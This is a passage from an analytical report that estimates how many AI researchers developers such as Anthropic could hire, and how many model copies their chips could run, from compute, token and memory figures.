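The figures also cover different kinds of work. Epoch AI points out that many OpenAI employees have support jobs whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. For example, Google's sales staff sell Gemini, so DeepMind needs few salespeople of its own. If OpenAI and DeepMind had equal headcounts, DeepMind would probably have more researchers.

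### Compute per researcher at Anthropic

Anthropic is the best case for calculating compute per person, because its accounts give both its number of staff and its compute spending for the third quarter of 2026. At the prices considered earlier, that spending would rent between 1.9 and 2.9 million H100e.

| Who is counted | People | H100e per person |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 5,300 | 360–550 |
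| Technical departments | About 3,000 | 640–980 |
| Technical departments without junior staff | About 2,550 | 740–1,140 |
| Researchers | 600–1,300 | 1,500–4,800 |

The headcount is for the last day of the quarter, while the spending covers all three months. Average staff during the quarter was probably about a tenth lower, which matters much less than the choice of definition.

The bottom row overstates the compute available to researchers, because some of the chips serve customers. Anthropic's filing shows that more than half of its compute goes to research and development, so the research compute alone is between about 700 and 4,800 H100e per researcher. This is an average, and it may not match what any individual researcher can use. A large training run directed by a small team can occupy much of the developer's chips for months, while other researchers compete for the rest.

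The ratio is more informative about change over time, as long as the definition stays the same. At the end of 2024, Anthropic had roughly 182,000 to 209,000 H100e and 940 employees, or about 190 to 220 H100e per employee. By the third quarter of 2026, compute per employee was 1.6 to 2.8 times as high, even though the staff had grown more than fivefold. Compute per researcher probably rose faster, because so many of the new employees were in sales and other non-research jobs.

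A rising ratio does not show that Anthropic has too few researchers, since the company may have bought the extra chips to serve customers. Costs give a better idea of what changing the balance would take. Each employee costs Anthropic over $100,000 a month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). For 5,300 people, that is at least $1.6 billion a quarter, about a sixth of the nearly $10 billion it spent on compute. At these averages, 10% more staff would cost about $160 million a quarter, and 10% more compute about $1 billion. Researchers probably cost more than the average employee, but hiring 530 of them would cost as much as 10% more compute only if each cost about six times the average.

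## Counting the researchers it could recruit, by training cohort

Anthropic could pay for another 530 researchers, but it would also have to find them. The number of people who already have the training limits how many it could find, and is a better guide than the company's fast-growing payroll. A doctorate usually takes at least five years, so a company or government that decides today to train more researchers will get few of them before the early 2030s. Until then, it has to recruit from cohorts that have finished their training or soon will.

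### From graduates to recruits

The calculation uses the same cohort identity as for chips, with two more steps, because people can be ineligible for a job or turn it down:

recruits = (sum over past years of graduates × share entering AI research × share still in it) × share eligible × share who accept

Eligibility covers nationality, security clearance and location.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 3,000 people graduate each year, 40% of them enter AI research, and 8% of researchers leave the field annually. Each cohort then adds 1,200 people, and after ten years the stock is:

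1,200 × (1 − 0.92¹⁰) ÷ 0.08 ≈ 8,500

If everyone is eligible and 5% to 25% accept, the developer gets about 420 to 2,100 researchers.

Most of that range comes from the last step, the acceptance share, which moves the result fivefold. The annual departure rate moves it by less than a fifth. If 4% left each year instead of 8%, the stock would be about 10,100, and if 12% left it would be about 7,200. Counting only the last ten cohorts also lowers the estimate. If cohorts of the same size had been arriving for decades, the full stock would be 15,000, and the ten-year count would miss 43% of it. It would miss a smaller share in a fast-growing field like AI.

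### American doctorates

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, surveys everyone who completes a research doctorate at an accredited American university. More than 90% of them respond, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). For the academic year that ended in June 2024, NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* lists 2,595 doctorates in computer and information sciences, including 295 in AI. It lists another 220 in data mining and machine learning under a separate heading for interdisciplinary fields.

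Those 515 people are a lower bound, because many students who write a thesis on AI receive a degree in plain computer science. An estimator could get an upper bound by counting every doctorate in computing, machine learning, electrical and computer engineering, mathematics, statistics and physics. That total is about 9,300, or 18 times the lower bound.

The thesis topic is a better guide than the name of the degree. The Computing Research Association asks doctoral departments in the United States and Canada about topics in its annual Taulbee Survey. Inside Higher Ed reported that, in an earlier edition, 28% of new computing doctorates specialised in AI or machine learning. The total also depends on how NCSES classifies fields. NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, which uses an older classification, reports that computing doctorates rose by 296, or 11%, in 2024, so there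 were about 3,000. If 28% of them were in AI or machine learning, that would be roughly 840.

The share of these graduates who enter AI research is harder to estimate. In the 2025 Taulbee data, 62% of American departments' graduates with a known first job went into industry and 32% into universities. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) puts the private-sector share for AI-related doctorates at 70% in 2023. Neither source measures the share entering AI research, because a new professor may well do AI research and a graduate in industry may work for a hedge fund, where starting pay can exceed $1 million. The 80% share in the table below is therefore an assumption, as is the rate at which people leave the field.

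| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing doctorates in 2024 | About 3,000 | NCSES |
| Share specialising in AI | 28% | Earlier Taulbee Survey |
| Share entering AI research | 80% | Assumed |
| Ten cohorts as a multiple of the latest | 5.4 | 8% leaving a year (assumed), 8% growth a year |
| Share staying in the United States | 93% | Taulbee Survey, 2025 |
| Stock | About 3,400 | Product |

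The growth rate is close to the recent trend. At the 63 departments that the Computing Research Association tracks, computer science doctorates rose from 897 in 2020 to 1,351 in 2025, or 8.5% a year. That trend will probably not last, since the same departments admitted 1,714 new computer science doctoral students in 2021 but only 1,446 in 2025. The 93% may be slightly too high, because departments did not know where 30% of their graduates had gone, and people who move abroad are probably harder to trace.

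If 5% to 25% of the 3,400 accepted, a company would gain 170 to 850 researchers. A government project open only to citizens and permanent residents would have far fewer to choose from, because 61% of computing doctorates in 2024 went to people on temporary visas. In the two fields named after AI and machine learning, the share was 69%. If 61% of the 3,400 were ineligible, about 1,300 would remain, though some who graduated on a visa will since have become permanent residents or citizens. A project that required citizenship would exclude permanent residents as well.

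### Chinese researchers at home and abroad

For China, it is easier to start from the total number of researchers and work back to the size of each cohort. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, puts the number of active AI researchers in China at 30,000, a figure from Digital Science, a research technology company that analysed publications up to 2024. Nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. If that applies to the 30,000, about 15,000 have finished training. If those 15,000 come from the last ten cohorts and 8% leave each year, the latest cohort would have about 2,800 people assuming cohorts grew by 8% a year, or about 3,800 assuming they grew by 20%.

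The 15,000 cannot be compared with the American 3,400, because Digital Science counts people who publish on AI, while the American figure covers people with a particular degree. Changing the definition can alter a count more than changing the country. City AM cites Digital Science as finding more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined, which would put the American number below 30,000. Yet ThePrint (2026) reports that Zeki, a firm that tracks AI researchers outside China, counted 220,520 "AI authors and inventors" in the United States in 2025, more than seven times as many.

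Migration determines which country can recruit from a cohort. The best evidence comes from authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submitted papers. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The United States therefore lost about 2.3% of the group a year. With only 100 people, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.4%.

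The same study suggests that fewer than 8% of researchers leave the field each year, at least among the best. All 100 still had a post at a company or university in 2025, whereas about 40 would have left at 8% a year. Some may have moved to other kinds of work, and people who publish at NeurIPS are probably more committed to research than most. If the true rate were 2%, the illustration would give about 11,000 researchers instead of 8,500.

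Fewer Chinese graduates now go to the United States. Of the 2019 authors with a first degree from China, 56% were at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. By 2025, nearly 70% of such authors were in China, according to City AM's account of an analysis by The Economist. The two samples may not match exactly, since City AM also reports that the share more than doubled, which would put the 2019 figure below 35%, but the share clearly rose in either case. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, although its chart plots net flows, which also fall when more people leave.

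American developers have depended heavily on this migration. A Paulson Institute study, cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, found that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. An American project that excluded these graduates would lose more than a third of that talent pool.

A Chinese project depends much less on researchers who return from abroad. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution tried to trace the careers of 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers, the latest from April 2026. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had never worked or studied outside China. Even if all 85 untraced researchers had spent time abroad, the share would still be 41%. Their 2025 study of the first five papers found a similar share among 223 researchers.

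People with American experience still mattered to DeepSeek. The 80 authors who had held an American affiliation were the most cited group, and most of them now work in China. The ten returnees Sheehan and Zhuang counted were also unusually influential. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Because a migration rate counts every researcher equally, a low rate can understate what a country gains.

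### Recruits without an AI doctorate

The American stock of 3,400 looks too small compared with existing payrolls. Anthropic probably employs 600 to 1,300 researchers. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each employ about as many, the four together have 2,400 to 5,200. That could exceed the estimated stock even before counting universities, start-ups and other companies. Some of these researchers trained abroad or more than ten years ago, but many must have entered the field without a doctorate in AI.

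Alec Radford, for example, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers, has no doctorate, and Dario Amodei trained as a physicist. American universities awarded about 6,000 doctorates in physics, mathematics, statistics, and electrical and computer engineering in 2024. If a tenth of them moved into AI research, they would add about 600 people a year, nearly as many as the 670 in the doctoral chain.

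Master's graduates could add even more. The departments in the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* awarded about 27,500 master's degrees in computing, so if 3% of those graduates entered AI research, they would add another 825 people a year. Including both groups, with the same assumptions about growth, departures and emigration, raises the American stock from 3,400 to about 10,500. The 10% and 3% are guesses, but a small change in who counts as eligible can triple the result. The supply of master's graduates is likely to shrink soon, because total enrolment fell by a quarter in 2025.

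People also become good researchers after they are hired. The 31 contributors who appear on all of DeepSeek's main papers had a median of roughly 700 citations in the 2025 study and 1,200 a year later, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own work. A search for potential recruits limited to already famous researchers would have missed some of them.

Experience with large training runs is much scarcer than general training in AI. Stanford HAI reports that companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, so few doctoral students can have helped train one. A developer may need only a few people with this experience, but without them its other recruits could waste months of expensive computing on avoidable mistakes. Staff lists and author lists from companies that have trained large models are better sources for finding these people than degree statistics, which do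 not identify them.

DeepSeek's size suggests that developers are likely to run out of people with this kind of experience before they run out of people with general training. Its seven papers have 356 authors in total, and 15,000 Chinese researchers would be enough for about 40 teams of that size. China does not have 40 developers as capable as DeepSeek, and a shortage of people with general training is unlikely to be the reason.

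### Meta's hiring drive

Meta's hiring in 2025 shows how quickly a company can recruit experienced researchers by spending heavily. In June it agreed to invest about $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its new laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. By late August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers and then frozen hiring in its AI division.

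Hiring 50 experienced specialists in about three months is very fast, but 50 is only 1 to 2% of the 2,400 to 5,200 researchers that the four large developers might employ. Most of the laboratory's nearly 3,000 staff came from existing Meta teams, so reassignment added far more people than recruiting stars did.

Meta wanted a small elite team, so the number it hired does not show how many would have accepted an offer. Its attempt to recruit from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, is more informative. Wired reported in July 2025 that Meta had approached more than a dozen people there, offering one over $1 billion across several years, and that none had accepted. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, joined Meta that October. An acceptance rate near 5% therefore seems more realistic than 25% for senior people who own part of a promising rival. New graduates and university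 researchers have less to give up and may accept more often.

Hiring from rivals also does not increase the total number of researchers. If four developers each assume they could recruit 25% of all researchers, together they have counted the whole field. An estimate for one developer is reasonable only if its rivals do not try to recruit the same people at the same time, and a bidding war would raise everyone's costs.

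### How fast states have built a workforce

The Apollo programme shows how fast a rich state can expand a technical workforce. According to NASA's histories, the agency's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, or 24% a year. Its contractors' workforce grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, or nearly 60% a year. Most of the contractors' workers were engineers, technicians and production workers, and many came from companies that already built aircraft and missiles. Anthropic's total staff has grown faster than either workforce, about 2.7-fold a year since the end of 2024, though from a much smaller base.

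The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a closer parallel for scientists. Robert Oppenheimer first thought that the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos would need about 50 scientists and 50 technicians. The laboratory opened in 1943, and by the end of 1945 the town around it had about 8,200 residents, including families. Nobody had trained for this work, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938. There was no time to train new cohorts, so the project took physicists, chemists and engineers from universities and industry, recruited graduate students, and used soldiers with technical training whom the army assigned to it.

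A state may therefore make up for strict eligibility rules if a large share of eligible researchers agree to join, at least in a war. Suppose that 39% of the broad American stock of 10,500 researchers were eligible for a government project, the same share as among computing graduates, and that half of those eligible joined. The project would get about 2,000 researchers. A company with no restriction on nationality would need to recruit a fifth of the whole stock to match that. In peacetime, a government that paid ordinary official salaries would probably recruit far fewer, since researchers could earn several times as much at a private developer.

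## Counting model instances from operations and tokens

A developer that cannot hire enough researchers may be able to run more copies of its models instead. The simplest estimate of how many needs three figures:

copies = operations per second the fleet delivers ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per copy)

The calculation uses the number of operations the fleet can perform per second, the number of operations the model needs per token, and the number of tokens per second a copy must write to count as one worker. The first comes from an estimate of the fleet, the second comes from the number of weights in the model, and the third is a choice. An outsider can make this calculation for a model that doesn't exist yet, without knowing about its chips' memory or the software that serves it.

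### What the training chips could run

Producing a token takes about two operations for each weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because after processing a token the chips work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each weight, which costs roughly another four. For a model with *N* weights and *D* tokens of training text:

training cost ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

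cost of generating one token ≈ 2 × *N*

tokens the training budget could generate ≈ 6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D*

A developer that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens could generate 45 trillion with the same number of operations, regardless of the model's size. A copy that generates 10 tokens a second around the clock produces about 315 million a year, so the training compute could run about 143,000 copies for a year.

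The number of copies running at once also depends on how long training took. If it took 100 days, the same chips could generate the 45 trillion tokens in another 100 days, enough for 521,000 simultaneous copies. Both results assume that chips generate text as efficiently as they train models, which they rarely do.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early version of this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He took his framework from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needs of human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky supposed that such a system would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ operations to train and need 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The number of operations used in training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies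 for a year each. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, claimed that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold.

Karnofsky's total is about 2,200 times the 143,000 in the example because his figures imply about 2,200 times as many training tokens. At 10 tokens a second, 10¹⁴ operations a second corresponds to a model with 5 trillion weights. Training it with 10³⁰ operations would take about 33,000 trillion tokens. A developer could probably get that many tokens only by training the model largely on its own attempts at problems. The chips would then have to generate each token before learning from it, which raises the compute per token to about eight operations per weight. The same compute used to run the model would therefore generate four times as many tokens as it was trained on, instead of three times.

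Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, applied the argument to GPT-4. He assumed that OpenAI had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, so its chips delivered about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. With 500 billion weights, each token would take 10¹² operations, so the chips could run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second. Davidson expected each later generation to have ten times the weights and ten times the training text. Training would then take 100 times as many operations, but generating a token would take only ten times as many. He therefore estimated that OpenAI could run ten times as many copies with each generation, or 3 million of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

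### Sparse models and longer reasoning

Davidson's rule implied that GPT-5 would have 5 trillion weights. Epoch AI, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), estimates that it uses only 50 to 300 billion for each token. Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they contain many groups of weights and use a few of them at a time. (This has nothing to do with the sparsity mode in Nvidia's datasheets.)

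Only the weights a model uses for a token add to the number of operations, in both training and running, so the training compute is still enough to run the model on three times as many tokens as it was trained on. But an estimator who uses a sparse model's total size will count far too few copies. GPT-4 is believed to have 1.76 trillion weights and may use about a tenth of them for each token. If OpenAI trained it with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations over 100 days, the same chips could run 69,000 copies at 10 tokens a second if each token used all the weights, or 690,000 if each token used a tenth of them.

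Recent models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so 10 tokens a second may no longer be enough to match one worker. The best evidence comes from METR, which tests models on tasks with known human completion times. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or 28 to 278 for each second of human work. If every copy needed that many tokens per second to keep pace with a person, the 143,000 copies in the example would fall to between 5,100 and 51,000.

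### Measuring a worker by the brain

Some estimators compare chips with the human brain instead of counting tokens. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match what a brain does, given the right software. An H100's peak is about twice that, so a fleet running at its peak could run about two brain-equivalents per H100e. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's chips for serving users performed about 10²⁵ operations a day. Dividing that by the seconds in a day and by 10¹⁵ gives about 116,000 workers, which Epoch rounds to 100,000.

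This method doesn't depend on how present models work, so it suits forecasts of systems whose design nobody knows but is a poor way to count copies of an existing model. GPT-5 would use between 0.8 and 5 trillion operations a second to write at the speed of human thought (about 8 tokens a second), which is at most 0.5% of Carlsmith's figure. The number of operations the brain requires is also very uncertain. Using Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second instead of Carlsmith's would raise the count for OpenAI to more than a million.

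### Epoch's count for OpenAI

Epoch's own estimate uses tokens. Epoch put OpenAI's fleet in autumn 2025 at about 1.1 million H100e (90% interval 0.8 to 1.4 million) and assigned 44% of it, or 480,000 H100e, to inference. At their 8-bit peak, those chips would perform 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations a day. Epoch's figure of 10²⁵ operations a day is about 12% of that, in line with its assumption that chips deliver 5 to 30% of their peak in inference. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, the inference chips could generate 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

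Epoch checked this against usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, a figure Epoch extrapolated from 2.6 billion in June 2025. At 4,000 tokens each, those messages come to 16 trillion tokens, and Epoch added 25% for customers who use the models through their own software. The total of 20 trillion is near the bottom of the range estimated from compute, which would make sense if some capacity was idle. Epoch combined the two approaches into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reported 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, but that figure covers all the tokens its models processed, so it probably includes input as well as output.

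The next step is to decide how many tokens count as a day's work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 80 million workers. GPT-5's performance on METR's tasks implies 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two standards and arrived at a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

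| Standard for one worker | Workers OpenAI could run, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations a second, as for a brain | About 116,000 |
| 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day, from METR's tasks | 2.4–24 million |
| 10 tokens a second around the clock | 22 million |
| 240,000 tokens a day, from thinking speed | About 80 million |
| Epoch's mixture of METR's tasks and thinking speed | 7 million |

The top of Epoch's interval is 750 times the bottom, and most of that uncertainty is about how many tokens a day's work takes. The range for that number spans a factor of 33, while Epoch's range for OpenAI's capacity, 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, spans a factor of 6. Exact figures for OpenAI's chips would therefore narrow the interval only a little. Epoch also limits the count to tasks that models can already do, so the estimate doesn't establish whether a copy of a model can replace a researcher.

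Some accounts of Epoch's estimate give tens of millions of workers instead of 7 million, probably because Epoch revised it. The article still describes the brain-based count of 100,000 as around 500 times smaller than Epoch's own, which would fit an estimate of about 50 million, but 7 million is only 70 times larger. The figure to quote is 7 million. These workers equal about 10 million full-time employees, since each works eight hours a day, seven days a week.

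The estimate is now a year old. Another year of the fourfold growth that Epoch AI found for 2024 and 2025 would bring the count to 28 million by October 2026. This assumes that OpenAI still gave the same share of its chips to inference and that its models needed as many operations per token and tokens per task as GPT-5. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true. Much of the capacity would also already be in use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

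### Forecasts for larger models

Forecasts for future models differ far more than estimates for existing ones, because nobody knows how much compute a future copy will need to run. Suppose a developer spends 100 days training a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. The table shows how many copies the same chips could run, with each copy producing 10 tokens a second except in the brain-based row.

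| Assumption about running costs | Copies |
|---|---|
| They rise in proportion to training costs, starting from GPT-3 | 10,000 |
| A copy needs as many operations per second as a brain (10¹⁵) | 23 million |
| Weights and training text grow equally (Davidson) | 28 million |
| The cost per token stays at GPT-4's level | 6.6 billion |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that costs per token would stay roughly flat. His evidence was that GPT-4 cost less to use by then than GPT-3 had at launch.

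The training formula helps to judge these assumptions, because the number of copies depends on how many tokens the developer trains on. To get only 10,000 copies, the developer would have to train an enormous model on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3 used, which would be a very wasteful use of the chips. To get 6.6 billion copies, it would need about 190,000 trillion training tokens, thousands of times more than recent models have used. Tens of millions is therefore the most reasonable of these answers for a run of that size. Davidson's assumption and the brain-based one agree closely by coincidence.

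The speed assumed for one worker can change the estimate by a further factor of 11. Davidson used 10 words a second, or about 13 tokens, as the benchmark for a person's combined writing, thinking and speaking, while an average typist produces about 1.2 tokens a second.

Amodei's claim that training resources could run "millions of instances" also depends on speed, because he expected each instance to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If human speed is 10 tokens a second, even one million instances at ten times that speed would need 100 million tokens a second. The chips from a 100-day training run could supply that only if the run had used about 290 trillion tokens. A developer could also reach that rate by adding chips or by running a version of the model that takes less compute to run.

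### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

A developer can run fewer copies of a model to make each one faster. To produce a token, a chip must read the model's weights from memory, along with stored data on the text that each copy has handled so far. Running many copies together on a chip raises total output because the chip reads the weights once for all of them, but each copy waits longer for its next token.

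AI 2027 gave the example of a developer running a model with 10 trillion weights on 1,000 specialised inference chips. It expected such chips to exist in 2027, each equal to 100 H100e. With 440 copies on every chip, the developer would run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. If it instead spread the model over groups of ten chips and served only ten copies per group, it would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but total output would fall from 19.8 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

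AI 2027's figure of 440 copies per chip is generous. Given the layer sizes in its example and an average text of 20,000 tokens, the stored data would take about 250 gigabytes per copy in 4-bit form, so the 11 terabytes set aside on each chip would hold only 44 copies. Many models compress this data, but AI 2027 doesn't mention the tenfold compression that its figure requires.

The best balance between number and speed depends on the work. A thousand slow copies can run a thousand separate experiments at once, but a long proof goes faster with one quick copy because each step depends on the one before. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an essay on a personal website, estimated that all the world's chips could support 6.8 million "digital employees", about the same as Epoch's figure for OpenAI alone. It argued that they could write as much code and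 as many documents as 68 to 680 million people, but would be no faster than people at clicking through desktop software, where they need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

AI 2027's best-known estimate is that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. That 6% is about 1 million H100e, a figure based on a disputed forecast of chip supply. AI 2027 kept the share low because it expected a company with so many automated researchers to run short of compute for their experiments. The estimate also requires the best model to shrink from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion within the year while becoming far more capable. AI 2027's detailed table gives lower figures, averaging 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second in the last quarter of 2027. Since 500 words are about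 670 tokens, the headline estimate implies 2.6 times as much total output as the table, and growth during the quarter can explain only part of the difference.

Counting operations provides a check, because AI 2027 based its figures on how fast chips can read memory. A model with 2 trillion weights needs 4 trillion operations per token:

1,000,000 copies × 667 tokens per second × 4 × 10¹² ≈ 2.7 × 10²¹ operations per second

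One million H100e can perform at most 2.0 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second, so the headline figure requires 135% of their peak. The table's last quarter requires 52%, and the example with 440,000 copies requires 200%. Faster 4-bit arithmetic might double the peak, but the chips in that example would then have to run at exactly their peak, which no fleet achieves. At 30% of their 8-bit peak, which is the top of Epoch's range for inference, 1 million H100e could run about 350,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. That is about a third of the headline figure, and each copy would be slower.

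### Why peak operations overstate the count

A count based on peak operations is an upper limit, and chips that generate text usually fall well below it. For example, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. At their 8-bit peak, an H100's arithmetic units could process 14,100 tokens a second for this model. But a single copy has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory for every token, and an H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. The copy can therefore produce no more than 48 tokens a second, or 0.3% of the peak.

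Serving more copies together raises that share. The H100 would have to serve about 295 copies at once to use its arithmetic units fully, but the model leaves only 10 of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory for the stored data of all those copies. Spreading the model over several chips frees more memory but adds delays while the chips exchange data.

This problem affects training much less, because the chips process many tokens at the same time. AI 2027 assumed that chips reach 40% of their peak in training, compared with about 12% in Epoch's central case for inference. If those figures are right, the chips used for a 100-day training run could afterwards run about 156,000 copies rather than 521,000.

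The error is smaller than average for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports Epoch's estimates that these chips supplied 50% of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity to run AI agents.

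## Counting model instances from memory and measured serving capacity

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. The chips running it have to hold everything it has read and done so far in memory. The more memory each agent takes up, the fewer agents a chip can serve, however fast it does arithmetic. Estimators can therefore count instances from the size and speed of the chips' memory, or from tests of how many agents a machine can serve.

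### What an agent keeps in memory

Most layers of a language model relate each new token to the earlier ones. Each of these layers calculates two sets of numbers for every token: a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information that later tokens use. Neither changes afterwards, so the chips store both in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them at every step.

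Chips handle a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, they process all the new input together and fill the cache. In the second, called decoding, they write the answer one token at a time, adding each token's key and value to the cache. Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, while memory speed usually limits decoding because the chips have to read the weights and the cache again for every token.

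An agent's cache grows quickly because every tool result and every reply becomes input for the next step. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, replays 393 coding sessions recorded at the firm. In tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. A tenth of requests had more than 272,000 tokens of input.

Most of this input is text the model has already processed. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that cached prompts make up more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Reusing the cache avoids a lot of computation, but the cache still takes up memory. Agents also account for a large share of the work chips now do. vLLM (2026), a project that develops model-serving software, cites OpenAI's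 figure that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined.

### A memory budget for one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides the figures for a worked example. A rack of 72 GB300 chips has 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and can read 576 terabytes a second. The open model Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. It compresses its keys and values, so its cache needs only about 35 kilobytes per token. For an agent with a context of 128,000 tokens:

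cache per agent = 128,000 × 35 kilobytes ≈ 4.5 gigabytes

agents that fit = (20.7 − 0.5 terabytes) ÷ 4.5 gigabytes ≈ 4,500 per rack, or 63 per chip

Reading speed lowers the number further. If every agent is to write 35 tokens a second, the rack has 28.6 milliseconds to read the weights and all the caches once. Epoch compared its calculations with 111 measured runs of a similar model and found that chips reached about 30% of their rated memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. In the remaining 23.6 milliseconds, the rack can read about 4.1 terabytes, so:

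agents served = (4.1 − 0.5 terabytes) ÷ 4.5 gigabytes ≈ 800 per rack, or 11 per chip

| Context length | Cache per agent | Agents that fit, per chip | Agents served at 35 tokens a second, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0.3 GB | 1,000 | 177 |
| 25,000 tokens | 0.9 GB | 320 | 57 |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.5 GB | 63 | 11 |
| 262,000 tokens | 9.2 GB | 31 | 5 |

Batching, or serving many agents together, reduces the memory read per token, but only up to a point. In this example, a rack serving one agent reads 504 gigabytes for each token it writes, nearly all of it weights. With 100 agents sharing each reading of the weights, the rack reads about 9.5 gigabytes per token. With 800 agents, it reads 5.1 gigabytes per token, most of which is the agent's own cache, which a larger batch cannot reduce.

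The last column of the table is a cautious estimate, because developers can reduce the amount of reading. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch thinks this can triple decoding output. The rack could then serve about 3,000 agents with 128,000-token contexts, or 42 per chip. Agents also pause while their tools run, and the rack can serve other agents in that time.

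The table leaves out the work of processing new input, which can exceed the work of generating output. Epoch estimated what all 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they had to process every request's input from scratch. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, they could produce 20 billion output tokens a second, enough for 168 sessions per chip at 35 tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens, they could produce 500 million, enough for four sessions per chip. Making the input 16 times as long therefore cut capacity 40-fold. An agent avoids most of this work if its cache is still in memory, so losing the cache adds a lot of computation. In one arrangement that Quilici and colleagues tested, requests often reached a chip that did not hold their cache. The chips reused only 29% of the input when they could have reused 96%, and their output was 40% below that of a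 simpler arrangement at a similar load.

### Tests with replayed coding sessions

Benchmarks avoid many of these modelling assumptions. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real coding sessions of up to 200 turns, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens per request. The testers add agents until the system misses its targets. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, three-quarters of requests must reach 20, 60 or 180 output tokens a second, depending on the tier, and 95% must start producing output within a few seconds.

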